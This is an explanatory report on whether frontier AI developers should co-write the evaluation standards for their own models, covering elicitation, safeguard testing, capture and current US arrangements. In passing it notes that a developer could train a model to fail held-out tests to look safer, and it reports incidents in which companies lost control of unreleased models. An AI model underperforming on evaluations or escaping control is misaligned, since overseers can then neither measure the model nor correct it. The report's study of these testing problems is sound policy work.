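# Should AI developers help write the standards their frontier models are evaluated against?

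## What is an evaluation standard for a frontier AI model?

An evaluation standard is a written rule that sets out what a company or public body must test, how to test it, what result counts as a pass, and what follows from the result. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and its developer is the company that trains it, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. A set of exam questions about virology is a test on its own, and becomes part of a standard when somebody adds a rule that a model scoring above a certain mark may not go on sale until its developer has added specific safeguards.

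*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) observes that companies and governments rely partly on evaluations when they decide whether to release a model. By December 2025, twelve companies had published their own safety policies, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models. Developers know these models better than anyone else. They advise on the tests, fund some of them and sometimes draft them, and they also have the most to lose commercially from a bad result.

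### Two kinds of evaluation

A dangerous-capability evaluation measures whether a model without safeguards could help cause serious harm, for example through biology or cyberattacks. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) describes one example, the Virology Capabilities Test. PhD-level virologists wrote its 322 questions about situations in a virology laboratory, and software scores the model's answers. A high score suggests that the model could guide someone through work that normally requires training.

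A safeguard is a measure that keeps people from using a model's dangerous capabilities, such as a filter that blocks certain answers. A safeguard evaluation tests how well these measures hold up against people trying to misuse the model. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) gives an example in its *Principles for safeguard evaluation*. Suppose a developer's usage policy forbids malicious cyberattacks. The developer should first turn that into a requirement that the safeguards prevent users from carrying out such attacks with the model. Testers can then try to get past the safeguards as an attacker would. The developer weighs their results with its other evidence, decides whether the safeguards are good enough, and repeats the process as people invent new ways around them.

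A refusal counts as a success in a safeguard evaluation, but in a dangerous-capability evaluation it leaves the model's ability unmeasured, and an attacker who gets around the refusal can use whatever ability the model has. OpenAI's framework, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), therefore calls for testing a version of the model that almost never refuses on safety grounds.

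The results of the first kind of test also determine how much depends on the second. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several companies released models with extra safeguards after testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. The public's protection then depended on the safeguards, and therefore on how well someone had tested them.

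### Why elicitation decides what a capability test can show

Elicitation is testers' effort to get the best performance they can from a model. They may write better prompts, give the model a command line or internet access, have it produce many answers and keep the best, or have several copies criticise each other's work. AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* cites research in which such techniques improved performance about as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute. *Frontier Lag* (2026) recounts METR's finding that differences in elicitation mattered much more than differences between model versions on certain tasks that require a model to act over many steps.

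A low score can therefore mean either that the model lacks the ability or that the testers did not find it. OpenAI's framework describes any one-time elicitation as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling". *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) concludes that current tests generally cannot rule out a given harmful capability.

Elicitation can also make a model look more capable than it is. If testers tune their prompts on the same questions they use for the final result, the score may reflect that tuning rather than the model's ability. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the international network of government AI institutes (NAAIMES), recommends separate sets of questions. As a rule of thumb, it suggests 70–80% of the items for tuning and 20–30% for the final result.

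Requiring less elicitation is an obvious way for an author with a stake in the results to weaken a standard. Two standards with the same questions and pass mark can clear different models if one requires a single plain prompt and the other requires weeks of work. METR (2024) made the related point, in early guidelines for evaluators, that active elicitation makes an evaluation harder to game.

### Seven decisions in a standard

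Whoever writes a standard has to settle seven things, and a developer could influence each of them.

1. Which hazards are in scope. The policies that METR studied set thresholds for abilities such as helping to develop biological weapons, carrying out cyberattacks or automating AI research. A developer can argue for a shorter list, or keep the list and narrow an entry: "help for novices" leaves out help for a trained biologist. Scope also includes what the attacker can do. Meta tested whether its Llama 3 model complied with harmful requests, but its tests did not account for people removing the safeguards, which further training does cheaply, as Paskov, Berglund and colleagues (2024), in *GPAI Evaluations Standards Taskforce*, point out.

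2. The test method. Software-scored questions are cheap and repeatable but miss the back-and-forth of real misuse. Red-teaming, in which experts play the adversary, gets closer to it. So do trials with people: in March 2026 researchers compared novices who had several frontier models with novices who had only internet search. Details matter a lot within a method too. Bengio and colleagues note that the make-up of a red team, its instructions, the number of attack rounds and the model's access to tools can all change what it finds. A developer can argue for the cheaper option each time, often sincerely.

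3. The pass threshold. The alarm might sound when a model matches a student, a typical expert or the best expert in the world. A developer sees the scores of its unreleased models before anyone else does, and can press for a line just above them. Bengio and colleagues found no established mechanism for checking, before release, a developer's decision about how much risk to accept.

4. How to validate the method. Somebody has to show that the results are true of the test setting, instead of being an accident of how the questions were worded, and that they carry over to the world outside. Developers hold many of the models and much of the data that such a check needs. They could offer only easy cases, or nothing.

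5. Who runs the test. The EU's AI Act allows for the developer, the EU's AI Office, or independent experts acting for that office. Outsiders still depend on the developer for access, information and time. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, give the case of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, which AISI and the evaluator Apollo Research had less than a week to examine.

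6. Who interprets the result. A model may get nine steps of a ten-step procedure right, and someone must decide whether that is reassuring. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, warn against companies "grading their own homework". They add that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of outside assessments that draw on non-public information, and they want auditors to be able to set the criteria themselves.

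7. Who may revise the standard. Somebody must, since test questions leak into training data and new kinds of attack appear. Paskov and colleagues think that a standard which cannot adapt may even do harm. But revision also gives a developer that lost the argument over a threshold a second chance to win it, or an opportunity to stall an update that would add a new hazard.

One poor decision in a standard can undermine the other six, even if they are good. For example, a strict threshold gives no protection if the test method cannot detect the ability. Even an excellent method achieves little when the developer alone decides what the result means.

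A company can also influence these decisions in several ways, which arguments about "industry involvement" tend to conflate. Advising means commenting on a text that someone else controls, and AISI consulted developers in roughly this way on its safeguard principles. Drafting means writing the text, and co-drafting means writing it jointly with the body that will judge the company's products. Funding means paying for a test or for the people who build it, which gives the payer some say over which tests exist. Voting means having a formal say in whether the standard takes effect. Self-testing means running the test on one's own product and reporting the result. A company can do some of these without the others, for example by testing its own model under a rule it did not help write, or by helping to write a rule that a government laboratory then applies.

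### What the errors cost, and whom

A test result that clears something dangerous is a false negative. A false positive flags something harmless. Sensitivity is the share of truly dangerous cases that a test detects, so a test that catches eight dangerous models out of ten has a sensitivity of 80% and lets two through. (Sensitivity is not enough by itself: a test that flags every model has a sensitivity of 100% and is useless.)

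Testers can't easily tell how sensitive a test is if it only ever produces clean results. They can include a positive control, a case that experts already know to be hazardous, to show that the test would have detected a hazard. A toxicologist testing whether a new compound causes cancer, for example, might give one group of animals a known carcinogen. If those animals develop no more tumours than untreated ones, the clean result for the new compound means very little. For AI, the positive control would be a model that can demonstrably do the dangerous task, and testers would put it through the same procedure as the new model.

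A held-out test uses questions that its owners keep secret from developers and out of training data. NAAIMES recommends private questions because a model that trained on a test may score higher than it would on unseen material. In tests for dangerous capabilities, misleadingly low scores are probably a worse problem, because a developer that knows the questions could train its model to fail them and make it look safer than it is. The US standards agency NIST has announced a voluntary programme that tests AI models on sealed-off data, though the first tasks concern image analysis rather than dangerous capabilities.

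The two errors hurt different people. A false positive delays a product, so the developer loses sales and perhaps its lead over a rival, and customers wait longer for something useful. A false negative allows a dangerous model to be released, and most of the harm may fall on people who never used it. The developer would face lawsuits and lose trust, but no company could compensate for the damage from an epidemic.

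Some simple arithmetic shows why this bears on authorship. Let $p$ be the probability, given the test results, that a model is dangerous. Let $F$ be the cost of blocking a harmless model and $N$ the cost of releasing a dangerous one. Blocking is the better choice when $pN > (1-p)F$, which is the same as

$$p > \frac{F}{F+N}$$

Suppose that $N$ is 99 times $F$. Society as a whole should then block any model with more than a 1% chance of being dangerous. Now suppose that the developer bears all of $F$ but only a tenth of $N$. Its own break-even point is $1/(1+9.9)$, or about 9%. These figures are made up, but the direction is the same whenever a developer bears a smaller share of $N$ than of $F$. A developer that sets the threshold by its own costs will tolerate too much risk, and it need not hide any data or act in bad faith to do so. (Regulators may lean the other way, since they tend to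 get more blame for disasters than for delays.)

Regulatory capture is a regulator's drift towards the interests of the industry it oversees and away from its public duty. Even without bribery, officials who depend on companies for expertise may come to see the problem as the companies do. According to *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), capture is more likely when innovation is rapid, the industry knows more than its regulator and resources are highly concentrated, and frontier AI meets all three conditions. *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, by Wei, Ezell and colleagues, treats industry participation as both an important part of policymaking and a possible cause of capture, so developers' participation alone is little evidence of capture.

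The hazards a standard detects are a better guide to its quality than who wrote it. A change weakens a standard if it makes the standard more likely to miss a real hazard, with no equal gain in detection elsewhere. A standard is rigorous if its tests demonstrably detect known hazards and later revisions preserve or improve that ability. A standard can become cheaper to apply without becoming weaker. For example, dropping a test does not reduce detection if the test has never caught anything the remaining tests would miss. Cutting elicitation time or taking a hazard out of scope does weaken a standard, unless something else catches the cases it would then miss.

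Frontier model testing is too recent to show how jointly written standards fare over decades, but drug testing has a much longer record. Drug companies help write the guidelines for testing their own products through the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), where experts from industry and regulators draft them together. According to *ICH*, an overview by the German drug regulator BfArM, the US Food and Drug Administration, the European Commission and Japan's health ministry established the council in 1990 with the industry associations of the three regions.

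## Who writes the standards for frontier models now?

No single body does for frontier models what the ICH does for drugs. In December 2026 the rules sit in a handful of company documents, government programmes and industry bodies, and developers have a hand in most of them. In the United States, home to most of the leading developers, nearly all of this is voluntary. (The EU has binding law, with a Code of Practice that developers helped to shape.)

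### The developers' own safety frameworks

A developer's safety framework is the closest thing to a complete evaluation standard that the public can read. It typically states the hazards the company tests for, the level of ability that should cause alarm, and what the company will do when a model reaches it. The company writes the framework, pays for the tests, interprets the results and decides when to change the rules.

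OpenAI has two such documents. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* describes the company's Preparedness Framework as the foundation for how it defines and manages the most serious risks, including its internal practices. Its Frontier Governance Framework turns the relevant parts into a public document about specific legal obligations, such as risk assessment, incident response and the use of outside experts.

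Because each company sets its own thresholds, "below our threshold" can mean different things at different companies. Suppose one developer's threshold is crossed when a model can guide a novice through dangerous laboratory work, and another's only when a model can help a trained biologist do something new. Two equally capable models, one from each company, could then be reported as above and below the threshold, and both reports would be honest. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act requires the largest developers to publish a framework and follow it, but lets them set the thresholds.

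### CAISI's testing agreements

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of NIST that tests frontier models, works through agreements with individual developers. The first were with OpenAI and Anthropic, and by May 2026 there were five. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the OpenAI and Anthropic agreements gave NIST access to each company's major new models before and after public release. They did not provide for public transparency about the testing.

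Here the government runs the test, unlike under a company's own framework. The developer still supplies the model, and signing is voluntary. OpenAI says its work with CAISI and the UK's AISI on capability assessments and safeguards against biological misuse led to concrete improvements in its systems.

CAISI's taxpayer-funded budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). In April 2026 the government hired a director and fired him within days. His successor resigned after a few months, and since then the head of NIST has also served as acting director. The centre is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It has stopped publishing its reports on how safely certain AI systems perform, and in August members of Congress began to ask why.

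The centre's independence from the White House is also in doubt. ABC News reports that, according to two former officials, the administration had asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing the news site The Information, describes a plan to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House. A White House official attributed the plan to coordination problems with the Commerce Department, which houses NIST.

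Critics fear that the White House could alter or mute the centre's findings to suit the industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. Neither account includes a case of an altered finding, but outsiders would struggle to notice one if the centre publishes nothing.

OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support. This is some evidence that developers don't simply want a weak tester, although a company might also prefer one federal tester it knows to differing state rules.

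Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, reports that the administration also asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from AISI until US officials had reviewed them. If release dates don't change, AISI, the better-funded of the two government testers, will have less time to test each model.

### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. The Congressional Research Service lists the National Security Agency (NSA) as the lead agency for the two parts of the order that are relevant here.

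The first is a classified benchmarking process in which government agencies measure a model's cyber capabilities to decide whether it counts as a "covered frontier model". The order does not define that term, but it gave the agencies until 1 August to do so.

The second is a voluntary review, in which a developer gives the government up to 30 days to examine a covered model before release. Accounts differ on which release this means. The Congressional Research Service places the review before the developer shares the model with "other trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) places it before public release, in which case some partners could already be using the model while the government tests it.

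The scope is narrow. A model that could coach a novice through growing a dangerous virus might never count as covered if it was mediocre at hacking. Agencies must also pay for the work out of existing funds. The Congressional Research Service says further gaps could arise if major developers decline to take part, if the criteria for covered models are too narrow, or if the review is too short to find the risks.

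The order sets no formal consequence for a bad result, and it explicitly excludes any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". It therefore lacks the last element in this report's definition of an evaluation standard, a rule about consequences.

In practice, developers have reasons to cooperate. In June the government placed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models, which effectively took them off the market, and then worked with the company on their security before they returned. It also worked closely with OpenAI before the July release of GPT-5.6. A company that has seen this happen to a rival may not feel very free to refuse a voluntary review. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) calls the result a "de facto" licensing system.

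### The framework that the public has not seen

The White House announced on 3 August that it had finalised the framework for these reviews. It did not disclose the document, the test metrics or the date when companies would start using the framework (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*).

On 4 August, companies came to Washington to go through the text. Forlini says they included Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and "a variety of smaller companies". She describes the text as the current draft and says it was unclear whether the framework was final. If it was final, the companies got an early look at rules that officials had written, but if it was still a draft, they may have advised on it or played a larger role. Outsiders can't tell which happened, or whether any threshold changed, without seeing the drafts.

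More than 25 organisations from the left and right, led by Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Center for Democracy and Technology, then wrote to the White House asking it to publish the framework. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports their argument that secrecy entrenches the biggest companies while everyone else works without seeing it. Stan also reports that the White House largely left smaller and open-source developers out of the preview, which is consistent with Forlini's list if only a few smaller companies were included.

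The administration had still not released the framework by 13 October, when Conner listed what remained unknown: which models it covers, who has access to it, and whether it prevents developers from sharing models with other governments.

There is a good case for keeping the test questions secret, because they can then serve as a held-out test. That reason doesn't obviously apply to which models are in scope, how long a review lasts or what happens afterwards, all of which one would expect a framework to set out. It is odd that the companies under review have seen the rules but independent researchers who might spot a weak one have not.

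### The September accord and its auditors

On 29 September, Trump and the heads or senior executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX (which now owns xAI) signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that each company promised "robust internal controls", an independent external auditor to check whether they work, and a board committee to evaluate the auditor's reports. The controls should monitor a model's capabilities and alignment and keep it from hacking into other systems.

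Trump called the accord "morally binding". Duball notes in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the parties announced no way to enforce it. The signatories left open the possibility of turning the steps into law later.

In early December the companies and a White House task force agreed on dates (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). By 31 December 2026 each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a roadmap for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will aim to hold a board committee meeting.

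So the auditors arrive up to a month before the standards they will presumably audit against, and each company writes its own standards. An independent auditor can check whether a company follows its rules, but nothing in the published commitments clearly makes the auditor responsible for judging whether those rules are strict enough. The company also chooses the auditor, and the auditor has no binding deadline to finish.

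*The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026) welcomes the accord as a path towards a self-regulation standard, but notes that other questions remain open. According to *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026), the next step may be an industry-run standards organisation, which the head of the task force has the power to permit.

### Bodies that developers founded or joined

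Developers also write technical documents together, mostly outside government. In 2023, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI set up the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body funded by its member companies. It publishes work on how to test and manage frontier models. The Forum can build agreement among developers on good practice, but it has no authority over anyone who disagrees.

The Appia Foundation, created in June 2026, focuses more directly on assessment. OpenAI helped to found it, and the Linux Foundation, a non-profit best known for supporting open-source software, hosts it. It plans to turn international standards and established frameworks, which tend to be general, into open specifications with practical criteria. Third parties would then check models, infrastructure and applications against those criteria. For example, a general standard might require "appropriate" testing,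 and a specification would have to state what an assessor should look for.

The people who turn "appropriate" into a list of checks hold much of the power, because they can make the same standard demanding or easy. An assessor who works from a checklist will mostly find what is on it. OpenAI's announcement presents governments as users of Appia's work, and leaves open who will pay for the specifications and who will vote on them.

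Two older ways of writing standards go through public or international institutions. NIST leads an AI consortium in which companies, including OpenAI, contribute to its work on measurement and standards. ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 is the joint committee on AI of the two main international standards organisations. Experts, many of them company employees, draft its standards, but national standards bodies vote on them. SC 42 is therefore the clearest case in this group of separating drafting from voting. The finished standards are usually sold, and committee drafts generally do not circulate freely.

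OpenAI lists nine standards bodies it takes part in, including ones for content provenance, internet protocols and authentication. Most of them do not set tests for dangerous capabilities, but a university laboratory or a consumer group would struggle to staff nine sets of meetings. A developer can therefore have a lot of influence over a standard without any formal privilege, just by sending engineers who know the subject.

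### OpenAI's playbook for outside evaluators

OpenAI has also published a playbook for third-party evaluations, which is in effect a reporting standard written by a developer. It covers what an evaluator should disclose about a test:

- the system tested
- the tools the model could use, and the evaluation harness (the software that runs the model through the tasks)
- the methods of elicitation
- the resources available
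- the checks that the evaluator made on the results

This is a sensible list. Readers can discount a reassuring score if they know from the report that the testers spent two days with a single prompt. The disclosures would also help others repeat a test or explain why two laboratories got different results for the same model.

But a duty to disclose effort doesn't require an evaluator to make any. An evaluator could disclose everything on the list by reporting truthfully that it used one plain prompt, gave the model no tools and ran no positive control. The list also sets no pass threshold or minimum amount of elicitation. It makes a weak test easier to recognise, provided that someone competent reads the report and has the standing to object. Outside evaluators also depend on the developer for some of the information they would need to disclose, such as which version of the model they had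 and what safeguards were active.

A developer gives up little by writing such a rule, but could still write a good one. OpenAI has an interest in a format that suits its own systems. It also benefits if rivals have to reveal how little testing they did.

### Who makes the seven decisions

The table covers the seven decisions for each of the main instruments. It leaves out the Frontier Model Forum, the NIST consortium and SC 42, where people draft many documents rather than a single standard for frontier models. "Undisclosed" means the government has not made the answer public.

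| Decision | Developers' frameworks | CAISI agreements | Order 14409 | September accord | OpenAI's playbook | Appia (planned) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hazards in scope | Developer | Undisclosed | Cyber capabilities, set by the order | Developer, within broad aims | None listed | Drawn from existing standards and frameworks |
| Test method | Developer | Undisclosed | Agencies led by the NSA; classified | Developer and auditor | Evaluator, who discloses it | Appia's specifications |
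| Pass threshold | Developer | Undisclosed | Agencies decide which models are covered; no public pass mark | Developer's minimum internal standards | None listed | Appia's criteria |
| Validation | Developer | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | No public rule | Evaluator, who discloses the checks | Still open |
| Who runs the test | Developer, sometimes with outsiders | CAISI | Government agencies | Internal team, with an external auditor | Third party | Third parties |
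| Who interprets the result | Developer | CAISI; the developer decides on release | Government agencies | Board committee | No rule listed | Third parties, against the criteria |
| Who may revise it | Developer | CAISI and the developer | The administration | The signatories; each developer for its own standards | OpenAI | Still open |

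## What are the arguments for and against developers as co-authors?

Most people in this debate think developers should have some part in writing the standards but should not write them alone. They disagree about how much of the drafting developers should do, at what stage, and who should pay for it.

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a US standards body for frontier models in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, published on 14 July 2026. Its board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers, and industry would probably provide most of its funding. The body would set benchmark thresholds, and models above them would count as frontier models. At first, developers would share these models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the assessment had proved effective, frontier models would have to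 pass it before being deployed in the US.

The body would update its tests often, perhaps every quarter at first. Hassabis wants it to develop them initially "in consultation with Frontier Labs", and eventually to write its own held-out tests independently of the labs. Consultation would make the labs advisers rather than co-authors, but he gives no date or condition for the switch to independent tests. A body that depends on developers' money could keep consulting them for years without breaking any rule in the proposal.

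### What developers know

The argument from expertise is that developers know the most about elicitation and how their safeguards work, so a standard written without them will probably miss things. For example, an outsider might not know that a filter checks a model's answers but not the files it creates.

People who worry about industry influence accept much of this. Wei and colleagues think industry participation is especially desirable when it gives regulators technical expertise and a better view of what companies are doing. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy (2026) say in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* that the expertise to test frontier capabilities has increasingly moved into the private sector. (Nguyen was the NSA's chief AI officer and Tabassi was NIST's chief AI advisor.) Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) say in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective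 Independent Verification Organizations* that the pool of qualified evaluators is small and overlaps heavily with developers' staff and contractors.

The best reply is that developers' expertise is a reason to consult them, but not to let them help draft the standards. A regulator can borrow their engineers, ask for comments on a draft, or require them to disclose how a safeguard works. Supporters of co-authorship can answer that an engineer who is present throughout the drafting will catch mistakes that one who only comments on a draft would miss. That seems right for the test method and its validation. It is much less persuasive for the pass threshold, which depends on how much risk the public should accept, and developers have no special knowledge of that.

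The gap in knowledge also makes developers' help hard to check. A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that companies prefer to fight in the "technical weeds", and compared this to arguing with the military about its own statistics.

### Rules that work and that companies will follow

A standard can also fail because it is impractical or out of date. LawAI's *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* describes, and partly criticises, a common view that legislators and agencies understand frontier models less well than the labs do, and that rules fixed in advance cannot keep pace with the technology. A rule might require a benchmark on which every new model already gets full marks, or a two-month trial for every minor update.

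However, the speed of revision depends on whether the standard's owner has enough staff, access to models and authority to change the text. A well-equipped independent body could revise faster than a committee of rival companies. One expert whom Wei and colleagues interviewed suggested that some companies may be deliberately slowing the work of AI standards bodies. Nguyen and colleagues would certify a developer's testing process and continuous monitoring instead of one model's result on one benchmark. Such a standard should go out of date more slowly, whoever writes it, so slow revision would matter less.

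One argument for co-authorship is that companies follow rules more readily if they helped write them. This matters most where testing is voluntary, as it mostly is in the US. The evidence for it is circumstantial. Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026), a Bloomberg story, reports that Anthropic and OpenAI both called the government's interventions in June and July excessive for the safety issues involved. Yet OpenAI's Sam Altman, Microsoft's Satya Nadella and SpaceX's Elon Musk all praised Hassabis's plan. Their praise is weak evidence that a company would obey a rule that blocked one of its releases.

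Companies also comply more readily when a rule requires less. The former staffer suggested that large companies may want the law to require what they already do, which would force competitors to match them without adding to their own costs. Compliance with such a rule would be excellent, but its tests might detect only problems the companies had already found. The compliance argument is also much weaker once companies must legally pass a test before selling a model, which is what Hassabis eventually wants.

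### Capture, and what 17 experts said about it

Wei and colleagues count a policy as captured only if it goes against the public interest and results from industry influence, so a bad rule that officials wrote without that influence doesn't qualify.

The researchers interviewed 17 AI policy experts in January and February 2024, for 40 to 60 minutes each. The interviewees worked in or had recently left government, universities, think tanks, advocacy groups and a foundation, mostly in the US. The researchers did not approach anyone who was then working for a developer of general-purpose AI. They showed each interviewee a table of ways in which industry can influence policy and asked which mattered most at the time. Two of the researchers then coded the transcripts independently.

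Interviewees most often named agenda-setting, or influencing which problems and solutions policymakers consider (15 of 17 interviews). Advocacy, such as lobbying and private meetings, came up in 13 interviews, influence through academia in 10, and information management, which includes withholding facts about a model, in 9. The high status of AI executives and engineers and influence through the media each came up in 7. Most of the interviewees who worried about capture expected it to produce weak rules or none. Most also thought that US AI policy did not yet reflect capture.

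These counts reflect the worries of a small group of experts and don't measure how often influence succeeded. The sample wasn't random, the table of mechanisms may have prompted some of the answers, and the study covered only harmful influence in the US. It also predates nearly all current arrangements for testing frontier models.

A company can set the agenda without a seat on a drafting committee, by publishing its own safety framework first or running workshops for officials. Keeping developers out of the drafting would therefore leave open agenda-setting, the most commonly named channel in the ranking. Supporters of co-drafting can fairly argue that a formal seat, with published drafts and recorded objections, is easier to monitor than a private dinner. That argument depends on the drafts being published, and the public has not seen those of the White House's current testing framework.

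### Tests that suit their author

A developer knows its own model's strengths and weaknesses, so if it writes the test, it can choose tasks the model handles safely or train the model on similar ones. Hassabis accepts part of this point. He says he wants independent held-out tests to prevent overfitting, where a model does well on the test but not on new cases.

Keeping test questions secret does not fix a narrow scope or a lenient threshold, however. Kalkar and colleagues describe a draft bill that Anthropic suggested to Congress. The government would act only if an evaluation found an "imminent catastrophic risk" from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or loss of control over a model, with the potential to kill at least 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage. Kalkar and colleagues object that such proposals put the developers' agenda ahead of harms that are smaller but already common.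 Even if these are the right hazards to start with, it would be hard to prove before a release that a risk is "imminent".

If several developers draft a standard together, each has a reason to block a test that favors a rival. But they can't be relied on to stop each other when they share an interest, such as in a shorter test or a higher threshold for raising an alarm.

### Smaller and open-source rivals

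Large developers might also write rules that only they can afford to follow. In *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader Regulatory Framework*, Graham Steele (2026) warns against locking in a system that benefits a few incumbents and their investors at the public's expense. He would give self-regulatory organisations a narrow role at most.

Unlike the worry about weak tests, this one is that a standard will demand too much, but the same standard could have both faults. It could require expensive paperwork that keeps small companies out and still use tests that miss dangerous models.

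Only three of the 17 interviews mentioned competition. One expert thought AI companies had not successfully commercialised their products and so were not yet trying to use regulation against rivals. Another said that regulatory barriers hardly matter when a training run costs a billion dollars. The first argument has weakened since early 2024, because by July 2026 both Anthropic and OpenAI were considering stock-market listings.

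Hassabis would exempt all models below the frontier, which protects most start-ups and universities. This exemption doesn't help the developer of a frontier model with open weights, which anyone can download and alter. That developer would find it very hard to meet a standard built around the filters on a hosted service, because users can remove filters from their own copies. Removing them creates a real risk, though, so a standard that disadvantages open models does not by itself show that incumbents designed the standard to favor themselves.

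### Public trust

On 16 September 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and groups including Common Cause, Consumer Reports and Public Citizen wrote to the US Senate asking for a law that would "empower the government, not AI companies" to set binding safety standards. They argue that the public has no reason to trust rules written by the companies, because the companies have released products that endanger users and have not been fully open about incidents in which they lost control of unreleased models.

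Polls are consistent with this. Kalkar and colleagues cite a Quinnipiac poll in which 86% of Americans favoured mandatory "independent safety standards" even if AI development slowed down. In a survey by Fathom, a non-profit that promotes independent verification, 56% would entrust guardrails to independent experts. But neither result shows what people would think of a standard that developers drafted and an independent body then checked.

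Nguyen and colleagues also doubt that the EU, the UK, South Korea or Japan would readily trust an industry-funded American body as the judge of international standards.

The best reply is that people may not trust standards written by the government either. In *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, Stavros Gadinis (2026) writes that since the Supreme Court's June decision in *Trump v. Slaughter*, every federal agency except the Federal Reserve answers to the White House. A president could therefore press a public tester to pass a favoured company or fail a critic. This is a good argument for independence from the government as well as from industry, but not for letting developers write the standards.

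### Who should pay for what

Nguyen and colleagues try to keep the industry's expertise while removing its financial influence. They would separate three functions from the outset:

- Specifications, which define what "safe" and "tested" mean, would run entirely on non-industry money.
- Developers would pay for shared test infrastructure, perhaps through an engineering body such as MLCommons, so that different evaluators' results are comparable.
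- Institutions with a record of serving the public interest would run the evaluations. Their example pairs RAND, for its national security expertise, with the Center for Democracy & Technology, for its work on civil rights.

Developers would commit money and model access together for several years, so that they could not quietly withdraw either. The access would include internal models, and developers would also lend engineers to build the infrastructure.

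This plan draws on a comparison with credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when companies that issued securities paid the agencies that rated them. That model undermined public trust, and Nguyen and colleagues see developers who fund their own evaluators as the closest parallel.

The plan has two weaknesses. First, it names no funder for the specifications, and CAISI's experience with its small taxpayer-funded budget shows that public money isn't guaranteed. Second, an engineer who builds the evaluation harness can limit elicitation without changing the specification, because the harness determines which tools a model can use and how many attempts it gets. The people who write the specifications would need to set minimum requirements for the harness and check that it meets them.

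Gadinis offers a precedent from accounting. The profession's own bodies set up an international standards committee in 1973. In 2001, after the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) refused to recognise the committee's rules without reform, the industry lost control of its successor. Board members became full-time, gave up their ties to firms and were paid by a foundation they did not control. More than 140 jurisdictions now require the standards. Industry experts could write the rules once they had stopped working for the industry. This arrangement may be harder to use in AI, because an expert who leaves a developer will soon be unfamiliar with its newest models.

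### Licensed private verifiers

Other proposals would have independent verification organisations (IVOs) do the checking. A public authority would set safety outcomes and license private bodies, which would compete to certify that developers meet them. LawAI traces the idea to Gillian Hadfield's "regulatory markets" and Dean Ball's "private governance", which Fathom turned into model legislation. Supporters think private verifiers would be closer to the technology than any agency, and that competition would keep their technical standards good and up to date.

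Kalkar and colleagues list the US laws and bills, and the main ones differ a lot in what they require.

| Measure | Status | Who must undergo verification | Who approves the verifiers |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER AI Act (federal) | Introduced July 2026 | The largest frontier developers, every six months | Department of Commerce |
| Illinois SB 315 | Enacted July 2026 | Large frontier developers, every year from 2028 | No named authority; auditors must be competent and financially independent of developers |
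| Connecticut HB 5222 | Enacted May 2026 | Nobody; voluntary pilot | Department of Consumer Protection, for up to five bodies |
| California SB 813 | Enacted September 2026 | Nobody | Government Operations Agency |
| Ohio HB 628 | Introduced December 2025 | Nobody | State attorney general |

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 813 on 9 September, according to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026), though some accounts, including LawAI's, still describe it as a failed bill. The version LawAI describes would have shielded developers from some lawsuits if they met a private body's standards. The enacted law sets criteria for verifiers but does not require developers to use one. OpenAI supported it and a companion law on registering auditors, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). The Business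 Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed both because they would create a Californian regime while national and international standards were still developing.

In Connecticut, a certificate would help a company in court but not fully protect it. The FRONTIER Act goes furthest for frontier models, and also calls for CAISI to develop evaluation frameworks and standards. CAISI, a public body, would then write most of the standards, while private verifiers would do the assessments.

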